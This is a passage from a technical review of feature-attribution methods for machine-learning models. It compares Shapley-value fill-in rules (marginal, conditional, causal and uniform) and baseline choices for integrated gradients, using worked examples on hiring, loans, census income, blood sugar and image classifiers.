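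Attribution scores can add up to different totals under marginal fill-in and the product of marginals. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example $f = x_1 x_2$, where the two features are always equal, both 0 half of the time and both 1 otherwise. The average output in the data is 0.5. If we draw the two values separately, half of the draws mix a 0 with a 1, and the average falls to 0.25. At the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, the scores therefore add up to 0.5 under marginal fill-in and to 0.75 under the product of marginals.

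The *do* in the last row comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It means that someone sets a feature to a value rather than observing that it has that value. For example, seeing open umbrellas is evidence of rain, but opening umbrellas doesn't make it rain. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed the rule in that row for attributions in *Causal Shapley Values*. It requires some knowledge of which features influence which.

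When every feature is absent, marginal, conditional and causal fill-in all give the average output over the population. The scores therefore have the same total, and the rules differ only in how they divide that total among the features. A reader told only that a score is "relative to the average applicant" doesn't know which rule produced it.

### Hiring movers

Merrick and Taly compare several of these rules on an invented system that screens applicants for a removal firm. The system records whether each applicant is male and whether they are a good lifter, and it recommends every man and nobody else.

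| Male | Good lifter | Share of applicants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% | 0 |
| no | yes | 0% | 0 |
| yes | no | 40% | 1 |
| yes | yes | 50% | 1 |

The applicant whose output we are explaining is a man who lifts well, so the output is 1. The average output is 0.9, which leaves a difference of 0.1 to divide among the features.

Under conditional fill-in, the four values are:

- neither feature kept: 0.9
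- "male" kept: 1
- "good lifter" kept: 1, because we draw the missing sex from the good lifters, who are all men
- both kept: 1

Whichever feature comes first raises the value by 0.1, and the other then adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so sex and lifting ability each get 0.05, even though the model ignores lifting ability.

Marginal fill-in changes only one of the four values. With "good lifter" kept, we draw the missing sex from all applicants, 90% of whom are men, so the value is 0.9 instead of 1. Being male adds 0.1 in either order and lifting adds 0, so the scores are 0.10 for sex and 0 for lifting. Under uniform fill-in, half of the stand-ins are men, so the value is 0.5 whenever sex is absent, and the scores are 0.50 and 0.

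Merrick and Taly also score a second model, which recommends only men who lift well. The table adds a single baseline (a woman who is not a good lifter) and causal fill-in to the rules they compare. Causal fill-in is based here on the assumption that sex influences lifting ability, that lifting ability does not influence sex, and that nothing else influences both.

| Fill-in rule | Hires men: male, lifter | Hires men who lift well: male, lifter |
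|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Product of marginals | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| Conditional | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| Causal | 0.10, 0 | 0.078, 0.422 |

The second model treats its two features identically, and this applicant has both, yet four of the six rules give the features very different scores because 90% of applicants are men but only half are good lifters. Merrick and Taly consider the unequal scores an artefact of the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend such results in a similar example, arguing that the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. Their defence seems right if the question is how this applicant differs from the average one, because being male could not explain any of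 the difference if every applicant were male.

Uniform fill-in gives equal scores here because it ignores how common each value is, which can be a serious drawback with real data. Merrick and Taly trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year, and looked at a highly educated person with a surprisingly low prediction of about 0.06. Uniform fill-in gave capital gain a score of −0.79 and every other feature a score of 0.04 or less in size. But this person, like over 90% of the people in the data, had no capital gain. A uniform draw from the range of possible gains is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every stand-in had a capital gain, and the model predicts high incomes for people with large gains. The average prediction for these stand-ins was 0.82, compared with 0.24 for the real population. Under marginal fill-in, capital gain scored −0.03 and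 marital status had the largest score, −0.10.

### Credit for features the model never uses

Most of the debate in the literature is about marginal and conditional fill-in. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal fill-in with a causal argument. They say an attribution should describe how a program's output depends on its inputs, so we have to separate the applicant's real characteristics from the values someone types into the program. Typing "female" instead of "male" doesn't change the value entered for lifting ability, however closely the two are related among real people. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it and draw the other inputs from the whole population, regardless of the value we set, which is marginal fill-in. On this view, the 0.05 for lifting is a mistake because it reflects the fact that good lifters among the applicants tend to be men, not how the program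 uses lifting ability.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional fill-in gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They worry that if a firm has kept a sensitive feature out of its model, a non-zero score could lead an auditor to think the model depends on it.

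Another of their examples has the model $f = 100x + y$ and a population divided equally between (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ always raises the output, yet under conditional fill-in the score for $y$ is about +16 at the input (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). Observing $y = 0$ shows that $x$ is 1, which adds far more to the output than $y$ can.

With conditional fill-in, a feature's score also depends on which other features are listed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose the output equals $x_1$, which is 1 for half of the population and 0 for the rest, and we explain an input with $x_1 = 1$. The scores must add up to 0.5, the output minus its average. If $x_1$ is the only feature listed, it gets the full 0.5. With one copy, whichever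 of the two comes first gets the whole 0.5, so each averages 0.25. With two copies, each gets about 0.17. Marginal fill-in gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 in all three cases. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could report different numbers for a sensitive feature because only one of them listed a close proxy.

The conditional distribution is also hard to estimate. The simplest method is to average the model's output over the training examples that share the kept values. Suppose the features are continuous and no two patients share a value for any of them. The first feature we keep then singles out the patient, so the value becomes $f(x)$ and the remaining features add nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all of them get the same score, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi point this out and try averaging over patients with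 similar values instead of identical ones as a remedy, but the scores then change with how similar the patients have to be.

### Questions about people who can't exist

Critics of marginal fill-in point out that features in real data are rarely independent. Suppose that every applicant in the loan example owes exactly 30 less than they earn, as do both the average applicant (40, 10) and the applicant we are explaining (50, 20). To get the scores of +20 for income and −30 for debt, marginal fill-in has to run the model on combinations such as an income of 50 with a debt of 10, which no applicant in this population has. Conditional fill-in uses only combinations that occur in the population. Once we know that the income is 50, we know that the debt is 20 and the output is 40, and the same is true if we learn the debt first. Whichever feature we learn first therefore accounts for the whole drop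 from 50 to 40, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of −5. Income's score changes from positive to negative even though both rules use the same reference population.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that $v(S)$ should be our best guess at the model's output when we know only the features in $S$. The conditional average is the best guess under squared error. They warn that treating dependent features as independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. "Wrong" here means far from the conditional values, which critics of the conditional approach don't accept as the target.

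Frye and colleagues argue, without relying on that definition, that a model's outputs for impossible combinations may be arbitrary because it has learned nothing about them. Such combinations are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model trained on. They do no harm in the loan example, because a linear rule behaves the same way everywhere, but a neural network might return anything.

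Their clearest evidence is an experiment on outlier detection where they knew the right answer. Each data point had 20 features. In normal points, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five were readings of the opposite value. Frye and colleagues trained an outlier detector that classified every point correctly, then checked whether the first five features got the five largest scores for each outlier. With marginal fill-in, this check failed for a quarter of outliers even with very little noise, and for two-thirds with the most noise. Conditional fill-in made far fewer errors. Marginal fill-in does worse because it takes features from another data point, which often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 and so creates new outliers. The experiment somewhat favors conditional fill-in, since the researchers generated the data and could sample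 from the true conditional distribution, which users with real data have to estimate.

Frye and colleagues also show how marginal fill-in can hide discrimination. If the other features determine a person's sex, or nearly do, a developer can rewrite a model so that it doesn't use the sex field but gives the same outputs for real people. They trained a neural network on census data to predict income, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The average marginal score for sex dropped to zero after the further training, but the conditional scores stayed similar.

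In the hiring example, conditional fill-in made a men-only policy look half based on lifting ability. The census example shows the reverse problem, since marginal fill-in made it look as if a model did not use sex, although its predictions had barely changed. An auditor should use marginal fill-in to test whether a model uses a sensitive field, and has a reason to use conditional fill-in to test whether the model's outputs carry the same information as that field. A low score under either rule alone does not rule out discrimination.

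### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that neither rule is right in general. It recommends marginal fill-in for explaining a particular model and conditional fill-in for learning about the world the data describe, and gives an example of each.

In the first case, a bank rejects loan applicants, and they want to know what to change. The researchers trained a logistic regression on real loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set the top ones to their averages one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The experiment illustrates what marginal scores mean, but its result was guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average, and logistic regression is linear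 in the log odds, which is what the researchers measured.

For the second case, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because genes that the model had dropped still got credit for their correlation with those it kept. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want that. But the advantage depends partly on which model one explains. When the researchers switched to an elastic net, the model's coefficients already spread much of the credit over correlated genes.

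The slogan in their title summarises the disagreement well, with two qualifications. Marginal fill-in is true to the whole model, including its behaviour on inputs it will never receive, and Frye and colleagues object that nobody should care about that behaviour. Conditional fill-in is true to an estimate of the data distribution, and Kumar and colleagues, who call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22", point out that an exact calculation would need $2^d$ different distributions.

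Heskes and colleagues reject both rules for questions about causes in the world. Suppose a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, at 10 extra rentals per degree, and the average day is 11 °C. The model then predicts 20 more rentals than average for a 13 °C day. Marginal fill-in gives temperature +20 and season 0 at any time of year. Causal fill-in also accounts for how warm the day is for its season. Suppose the day is in winter, when 3 °C is normal. If season comes first, it lowers the expected output by 80, and the actual temperature then raises it by 100. If temperature comes first, it adds 20, and season adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −40 for season and +60 for temperature. For a 13 °C day in autumn, when 15 °C is normal, the same steps give +20 for season and 0 for temperature.

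Conditional and causal fill-in give the same numbers in this example, but they give different numbers when the influence runs the other way. If a model of hotel bookings uses only the season, conditional fill-in still gives temperature some credit, since a warm day suggests summer. Causal fill-in gives temperature an attribution of zero because heating the air doesn't change the season.

Janzing and colleagues also use Pearl's *do*, but they arrive at marginal fill-in because they apply it to the program's inputs instead of to the world. The term "interventional" is therefore easy to misread. Shapley values with that label, including those from TreeSHAP's interventional mode, are marginal, and computing them involves no assumptions about how one characteristic of a person affects another.

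### Why the uniqueness theorem doesn't settle the dispute

Both sides of this dispute can cite Shapley's theorem, as can two lenders with different references, because the theorem takes the value function $v$ as given. Both the fill-in rule and the reference are part of $v$.

One condition is that a feature that never changes $v$ gets a score of zero. A feature the model ignores can still get a nonzero score, though people tend to read the condition as ruling this out. In the hiring example, lifting ability never changes the model's output, but under conditional fill-in it changes $v$ from 0.9 to 1 when it is added first, so its score of 0.05 is consistent with the theorem. The condition about equal scores also applies to $v$ rather than to the model. The model that hires men who lift well treats its two features alike, but the marginal value function does not, because keeping "male" alone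 gives 0.5 and keeping "good lifter" alone gives 0.9.

Sundararajan and Najmi respond by placing the conditions on the model itself. Besides completeness, they require that:

- a feature the model ignores gets zero
- scores add up when models do
- features that the model treats alike get equal scores if they have equal values in the input and in the baseline
- units and zero points don't matter
- raising a feature never lowers its score if the model's output never falls as that feature rises

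Setting aside some technical conditions, only Shapley values with a single baseline meet all of these requirements. The result excludes conditional fill-in mostly by assumption. Anyone who wants correlated genes to share credit will reject the first requirement, as Chen and colleagues do for that case. The result also takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't help with choosing one.

Kumar and colleagues question the theorem even where the fill-in rules agree. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, where the features are independent and both average zero, and suppose we are explaining the input (1, 100). If either feature is absent, the average output is 0, so whichever feature is added second gets the whole output of 100. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 50. The scores would be equal even if one feature's value were typical and the other's extreme. Completeness and the condition about equal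 scores alone force this result, because the two features change $v$ in the same way. Kumar and colleagues also question the condition about sums of games, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient". They see little meaning in the sum of two games, but without this condition, the remaining conditions would allow more than one general rule for dividing the total.

### What SHAP software computes

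Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional fill-in. Their KernelSHAP algorithm then assumes that features are independent, which turns the conditional distribution into the marginal one. As Aas and colleagues write it out, the algorithm computes

$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

where $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(K)}$ are the members of the reference sample. In the hiring example, the published definition gives scores of 0.05 and 0.05 while the algorithm gives 0.10 and 0, and both go by the name of SHAP.

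*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) says that marginal fill-in is still the default in KernelSHAP. Janzing and colleagues reported in 2019 that the developers had already changed SHAP's software for tree models toward marginal fill-in. Janzing and colleagues also urged people not to "improve" KernelSHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately, since they consider the marginal distribution better than the conditional one it is used to approximate.

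TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode was an attempt at conditional fill-in using the branch counts stored in the trees, but it captures only some of the dependence between features. Suppose a single tree makes the men-only hiring decision by splitting on sex. When sex is absent, the software averages the two branches with weights of 90% and 10%, whether or not "good lifter" is present, because the tree contains no information about lifting. Sex therefore scores 0.10 and "good lifter" scores 0, the same as with marginal fill-in. Frye and colleagues found that on the drug survey, the path-dependent scores roughly tracked the marginal ones, while the conditional scores matched those from their 1,024 separately trained models.

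### Keeping the stand-ins plausible

Several proposals try to avoid impossible inputs without fully adopting conditional fill-in. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object to marginal fill-in because it depends on the model's behaviour outside the data, and to conditional fill-in because it depends too heavily on the data's distribution. Their method, ManifoldShap, evaluates the model only in an estimated region of realistic inputs.

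RelShap, which Lee and colleagues released in August 2026, uses exact rules instead of an estimated region. Many data sets come from databases in which some columns determine others. In the paper's loan example, age determines a "life stage" column, whose values are young, middle and older. Marginal fill-in can keep an applicant's age of 35 and fill in "older" from someone else's record. RelShap finds such rules in the database, in the data and in the query that produced the table, and allows only stand-ins that obey them. If it finds no rules, it uses marginal fill-in.

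For a rejected 35-year-old, KernelSHAP gave life stage the largest score, 0.23, and RelShap gave it exactly zero. The 0.23 shows that the model uses life stage, since marginal fill-in gives zero to any feature that a model doesn't use, so RelShap's zero doesn't correct an error. RelShap gives life stage zero because age already determines it. Conditional fill-in can do the opposite and give a nonzero score to a feature that the model doesn't use. RelShap's zero may suit a reader who regards age and life stage as one fact about the applicant, but it would mislead an engineer deciding which column to remove.

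Lee and colleagues also ran a controlled test with a model that depended only on age for possible inputs and misbehaved for impossible ones. They counted how many of the feature groups in each calculation broke the rule linking age and life stage:

| Method | Groups that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP (marginal) | 31.8% |
| Conditional fill-in, estimated | 4.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| RelShap | 0% |

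RelShap always ranked age first, while the other methods sometimes ranked life stage first. This result is less informative than the counts, because a model built to misbehave only on impossible inputs will always make the method that excludes them look better. The counts show that estimating the data distribution removes most impossible inputs but not all. On the study's other data sets, which had more rules to break, the average share of impossible inputs for standard software was between 64% and 93%, depending on the type of data set and which rules were enforced. RelShap's weakness is that it relies on the rules it finds, which can be coincidences in a small data set.

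A simpler remedy is to make related features absent together. Pliatsika recommends this for categories stored as several yes-or-no columns, where filling in each column separately could produce an applicant who both rents and owns the same home. Pliatsika also describes doing the same for the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. Grouping prevents impossible combinations within a group, but not between groups, and the user gets one score for the group instead of a score for each feature.

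*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of rule helps the people who read the scores. It compared eight variants, including single baselines and marginal, product-of-marginals, uniform and conditional fill-in. Thirty-seven participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews using the same interface. No variant reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions over showing no explanation. With conditional fill-in, though, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times those with no explanation. Participants found the product of marginals clearest and rated uniform fill-in and a zero baseline as confusing. Because they were judging whether cases were risky, not whether the model was sound, the results don't show which rule would help an engineer or an auditor.

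## Is there a neutral baseline?

A single baseline is the easiest fill-in rule to state and takes the least compute. It would also be easy to interpret if some input could stand for "nothing". Sundararajan and colleagues advised users of integrated gradients to look for such an input. As Cui and Fan summarise the advice in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026), the model's score for the baseline should be near zero, and the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal". The usual choice for photographs is an all-black image.

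### Black pixels and blood sugar

Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope for each pixel by $x_i - x'_i$, the gap between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, this gap is 0 for a black pixel, so the pixel's score is 0 however steep the slope. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a killer whale photograph that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence, even though the scores do not highlight the black parts of the animal. With a white baseline, the black parts could receive nonzero scores, but any pure white pixels would score 0. Any single-colour baseline gives a score of 0 to pixels of its own colour.

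The same article gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Suppose we ask why it predicts a high risk for a patient whose blood sugar is 0, a fatal level. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets a score of 0. The scores still add up correctly because the baseline's output also includes the danger from low blood sugar, so that danger cancels in the subtraction. Shapley values with the same baseline have the same problem, since replacing a 0 with a 0 changes nothing.

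A normal blood sugar level would be a better baseline for this patient, but no number on the blood sugar scale means "unknown". Even a normal reading rules out a dangerous condition, so a doctor who sees one should worry less than a doctor who has no reading.

The zero scores are sometimes correct. The article points out that the inventors of integrated gradients knew about them, and that a feature that really is missing should get no credit. But the formula treats a missing pixel and a black pixel the same way.

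The baseline also affects the attributions of pixels that differ from it. In the article's examples, the output for the correct class rises quickly while the image is still very dim, then barely changes as the image brightens. Most of the total attribution therefore comes from slopes at nearly black images, which are unlike the photographs the network trained on.

### Blur, noise and averages

The article compares four alternatives to a single-colour baseline. The table shows what each one misses in a greyscale image whose pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white. It gives the gap $|x_i - x'_i|$ between input and baseline for three kinds of pixel, averaged over random draws where the baseline is random. A pixel with zero gap always scores zero, but a large gap doesn't guarantee a large score, because the score also depends on the slope.

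| Baseline | Black pixel | Mid-grey pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All mid-grey | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Farthest image | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blurred copy, deep inside a patch of one colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform noise | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise added to the image, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the farthest image, every dark pixel becomes white and every light pixel becomes black, so no pixel matches its baseline. But this makes a high-contrast negative of the photograph, in which the outline of the whale would still be visible. Using it as a baseline treats the opposite of a colour as the absence of that colour. The article objects that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so the scores no longer explain the prediction relative to a lack of information.

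A blurred copy looks more like missing information to a person. Using one as the baseline means assuming that the signal is in the detail, so pixels that differ from their neighbours get more credit. Blurring a large black patch leaves its middle black, so the middle of the whale would again score zero and its edges would get the credit.

Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value, with all values equally likely. This treats neighbouring pixels as unrelated, which they rarely are in photographs, and some pixels will match the baseline by luck. About one mid-grey pixel in ten gets a baseline value within 0.05 of its own, so the map has dim specks that move with every new draw. (Averaging over many draws removes the specks, but it also changes the comparison, as the next section explains.)

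A Gaussian baseline adds noise to the image itself, so it is a grainy copy of the photograph. If the noise is weak, the copy shows the same animal, and the model's outputs for the two images may be almost equal, which leaves little difference to explain. Anything the noise leaves intact receives no attribution. As the noise gets stronger, with pixel values kept in their valid range, the baseline approaches uniform noise.

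Another common choice is the average input, which assumes that average values are unremarkable. This baseline gives zero attribution to any feature at its average value. It can also be an input that never occurs in practice, such as the 90% male applicant in the hiring example.

The remaining option is to choose a baseline input based on the model's output for it, on the theory that an uninformative input should produce an uninformative prediction. Several recent proposals do this, but they use different definitions of an uninformative prediction.

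### Baselines for tables of data

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) tested six kinds of baseline on tabular data: a constant, the farthest input, a blurred copy, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, and an "expectation" baseline computed from a sample of the training data. It combined each with four attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, and DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks). The five data sets covered physical activity, card fraud, crime in American communities, spam and reoffending, with between 11 and 561 features.

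Blurring makes little sense for a table, because the order of its columns is arbitrary. Haug and colleagues therefore shuffled the columns 1,000 times, blurred each version and averaged the results. To judge a baseline, they replaced the features with the highest attribution scores with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. A steep fall suggests that the model relied on those features.

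No baseline was best everywhere. The expectation and Gaussian baselines generally did well, and the constant and blurred baselines performed almost identically to each other. The farthest-input and uniform baselines were often little or no better than a random ranking of the features. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well, though Haug and colleagues warn against reading much into this because one class made up 99.8% of the cases.

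The poor result for uniform noise is the opposite of what the earlier article found for photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform draws fall outside the real data when columns have very different distributions, and that the farthest input may be an outlier. The first explanation fits Merrick and Taly's census example, where uniform draws gave almost everyone a capital gain. The good result for the constant baseline may be partly due to how the data were prepared. Haug and colleagues had rescaled every continuous feature to have an average of zero, so if their constant was zero, it was also the average of each of those features. In a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, however, zero is just one of the categories.

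These results support baselines that resemble the data, but only weakly. The test replaces features with noise, and another replacement could favour another baseline. (A later section takes up that problem.)

Haug and colleagues also distinguish baselines that are the same for every input, such as a constant, from baselines that change with the input, such as a blurred copy. This matters when comparing two people's scores. If each loan applicant has a different baseline, scores of +20 for one applicant's income and +10 for another's are measured from different points.

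### Two answers about one forecast

A baseline can resemble the data and still not be neutral. The Lorenz-63 network that Higgs and colleagues trained has only three inputs, $x$, $y$ and $z$, so they could plot its scores for every part of the system. The system's states trace out a butterfly shape over time. Near the middle of the butterfly, a tiny change in $x$ or $y$ can decide which wing the system moves to next, while small changes out on the wings usually matter much less.

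With the average state as the baseline, integrated gradients gave all three inputs little importance near the middle. Higgs and colleagues then computed SHAP values using a local background of real states close to the one they were explaining. With this background, $x$ and $y$ were most important in the middle region, where the paths diverge. The switch from integrated gradients to SHAP does not seem to explain the difference, because the two methods gave similar results when both used the average state.

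Both sets of scores are correct. The average state lies near the middle of the butterfly, so a state there differs little from the baseline and scores low for the same reason that a black pixel does. The scores with the average baseline explain why the forecast differs from the forecast for an average state. The scores with the local background show how the forecast depends on small, realistic departures from the current state. A forecaster worried about errors in today's measurements needs the local background, and the average baseline would badly mislead them.

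Higgs and colleagues also tried a baseline at the far edge of the left wing. Importance was then close to zero around that point and grew towards the right wing, whereas with the average baseline it had been about equal in the two wings. They conclude that an input may look important only because its value is far from the baseline.

Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) report a similar result for a network that estimated the global average temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. When the input was the map for 2022, a baseline of 0 °C everywhere gave credit to broad areas of the tropics and subtropics. The average map for 1850–1880 instead highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans, the regions that made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period. A 2025 baseline gave only small scores, because the two years differed by just 0.3 °C. A climate scientist could defend any of the three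 baselines, but none represents an absence of temperature.

### Should the output decide?

The original advice set one condition on the baseline's content and another on the model's output for it. The two can conflict, as in the blood sugar example, where an all-zero patient looks empty as a row of data but gets a high risk score. Most of the recent proposals keep one condition and drop or change the other.

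Cui and Fan drop the condition that the baseline's output be near zero. Their main example is DETR, a model that finds objects in a photograph and returns a class score and box coordinates for each. When they gave it a black image, it still returned boxes and scores. An input that brings a class score near zero won't necessarily put the corners of the box at zero too, so one input can't be expected to meet the condition for every output. They conclude that the user may choose any image as the baseline, provided everyone reads the attribution scores as explaining the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and for the baseline. To explain a photograph as a whole, they recommend an all-zero image.

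Their objection to the near-zero rule is convincing for models with several outputs, but their case for the all-zero image is weaker. They argue that people and models both treat pixel values as amounts above zero, but zero no longer means black after the mean is subtracted from the data. They also judge explanations by how closely the scores add up to the difference in output. Every baseline passes that test if the computation is accurate enough, so the all-zero image would pass even though the black parts of the whale would still score zero.

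### The nearest undecided input

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, take the opposite position and define neutrality by the model's output. A baseline is neutral if a two-class model gives each class a probability of one half, which puts it on the decision boundary. They credit Izzo and colleagues (2020) with an earlier version of this idea that worked only for single-layer networks. Many inputs lie on the boundary, so they also require the baseline to lie within the range of the real data and to be the boundary point closest to the input. A path from a more distant point may cross the boundary several times and mix slopes from unrelated parts of the model.

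Their algorithm finds candidates by moving an input towards randomly chosen examples of the opposite class, in steps that get smaller as the prediction nears one half. It found points on the boundary on four synthetic data sets, including one of simulated brain images. In their examples, a well-placed baseline made all the scores positive, while a poorly placed one gave a mix of positive and negative. Morasso and colleagues take the positive scores as a sign of a good explanation.

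However, the positive scores follow from the geometry. The shortest route from a boundary to a point leaves the boundary at a right angle, and so runs along the gradient there. Each feature's gap is therefore proportional to its slope, and the product of the two is proportional to the slope squared, which can't be negative.

The loan model shows what this costs. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score at least 60. With the closest point on that boundary as the baseline, the scores are

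$$\phi_i = \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}\,\bigl(f(x) - 60\bigr),$$

where $w_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$. The applicant with income 50 and debt 20 is 20 points short. The closest boundary point is about (53.1, 15.4), so income gets −6.2 and debt gets −13.8. (Both are negative because they measure support for approval. As support for rejection, both would be positive.)

A second applicant, with income 35 and debt 10, also scores 40. The formula depends only on the score, so this applicant gets the same −6.2 and −13.8. Against the average applicant, the first applicant gets +20 for income and −30 for debt, and the second gets −10 and 0. In a linear model, then, the closest boundary point shows which small changes would reverse the decision, but not how rejected applicants with the same score differ.

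The scores also depend on the features' units, because the units affect which boundary point is closest. If the lender records income in dollars but leaves debt in thousands of dollars, an extra thousand dollars of income counts as a distance of 1,000, while the same amount of debt counts as 1. The closest boundary point then has almost the same income as the applicant, so debt gets nearly all of the −20. Rescaling every feature by its spread in the data would remove the dependence on units, but the scores would then depend on the spread.

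### A whole set of neutral inputs

In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) starts from the prediction one would make with no information about the case. This neutral prediction is the average outcome for a model that predicts a number, and the frequency of each class for a classifier. Hentschel then asks which inputs produce that prediction and finds that there are usually many.

The paper's example is

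$$f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2,$$

where both features are independent and follow a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 2, so any input on the curve $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2 = 2$ is neutral. The average input, (0, 0), is not on the curve. Its output is 1, because squaring makes the average of the outputs higher than the output for the average.

The input (3, 0) has output 4. Because $f$ is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, integrated gradients gives each feature the change in its own term from the baseline to the input.

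| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average input, (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neutral input (−1, −2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Neutral input (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Neutral input closest to (3, 0) | 2 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Neutral input closest to the average | 2 | 2.13 | −0.13 | 2 |
| All neutral inputs, weighted by how common they are | 2 | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

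The neutral inputs (−1, −2) and (1, 2) are equally common in the data and produce the same output, but $x_1$ gets none of the credit when one is the baseline and twice the total when the other is. A baseline's neutral output therefore determines what the scores add up to, but not how that total is divided among the features.

Hentschel responds by using the whole set, as in the last row. In practice, the method weights each observed input by how close its prediction is to the neutral one and averages the scores over the weighted inputs, so every baseline is a real case. If someone needs a single baseline to show an auditor, Hentschel suggests the neutral input closest to the average but warns that it may be an unrealistic combination of values.

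### Moving the prediction instead of the input

*FRInGe* also sets the output first but uses a different neutral prediction, the maximum-entropy one, which gives every class the same probability. The method starts from the photograph and changes it in small steps so that the prediction becomes more even. The last image in the sequence is the baseline.

The sequence doesn't always reach an even prediction. The paper measures the remaining mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With no limit on how far each step may move the image, the average was 0.15 for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and 2.4 for the larger ResNet-50. A prediction split evenly among 90 of 1,000 classes would also have a divergence of 2.4. The full method limits the steps, which tended to increase the mismatch. The scores still add up to the difference in output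 between the input and the image that the method reached, but the prediction for that image may be uneven.

A more basic problem is that an image can produce an even prediction without being empty. In one of the paper's illustrations, a simplified version of the method made the prediction much more even through small, speckled changes that left the pictures looking like the original. A viewer would still see the object in them, so they are neutral only in terms of the classifier's prediction. The full method discourages such changes by favouring smooth images, which are easier to look at. But favouring smoothness brings back an assumption about what an uninformative image looks like, which setting the output first was supposed to avoid.

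### Can the definitions agree?

The differences between these definitions are largest when one outcome is rare. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a model gives one patient a risk of 10%. The last column shows what the patient's scores would have to add up to, measured in probability. (Hentschel works with log-odds, on which the signs are the same.)

| Definition | What makes a baseline suitable | Model's output for it | Total to explain |
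|---|---|---|---|
| Original advice | No signal, and a score near zero | About 0 | About +0.10 |
| Cui and Fan | The user's choice, all zeros by default | Whatever the model returns | Depends on that output |
| Morasso and colleagues | Closest realistic input on the decision boundary | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| *FRInGe* | An even prediction | 0.50, if the method gets there | −0.40 |
| Hentschel | The prediction one would make knowing nothing about the patient | 0.01 | +0.09 |

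By Hentschel's definition, the scores explain why the patient's risk is ten times the usual rate. By the definitions that use 0.50, they explain why the model predicts that the patient is more likely to be healthy than ill. A doctor deciding whether to order more tests would probably want the first explanation, because an even chance of a rare disease is too alarming to be a neutral baseline.

The outputs sometimes coincide. If a model has two equally common classes, the decision boundary, the even prediction and the usual rate are all 0.50. If it has 1,000 equally common classes, an even prediction gives each a probability of 0.001, which matches the usual rate and also satisfies the original near-zero rule. Cui and Fan suggest that the rule went unchallenged partly because people mostly applied integrated gradients to classifiers of this kind, whose final step pushes the probabilities of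 most classes close to zero.

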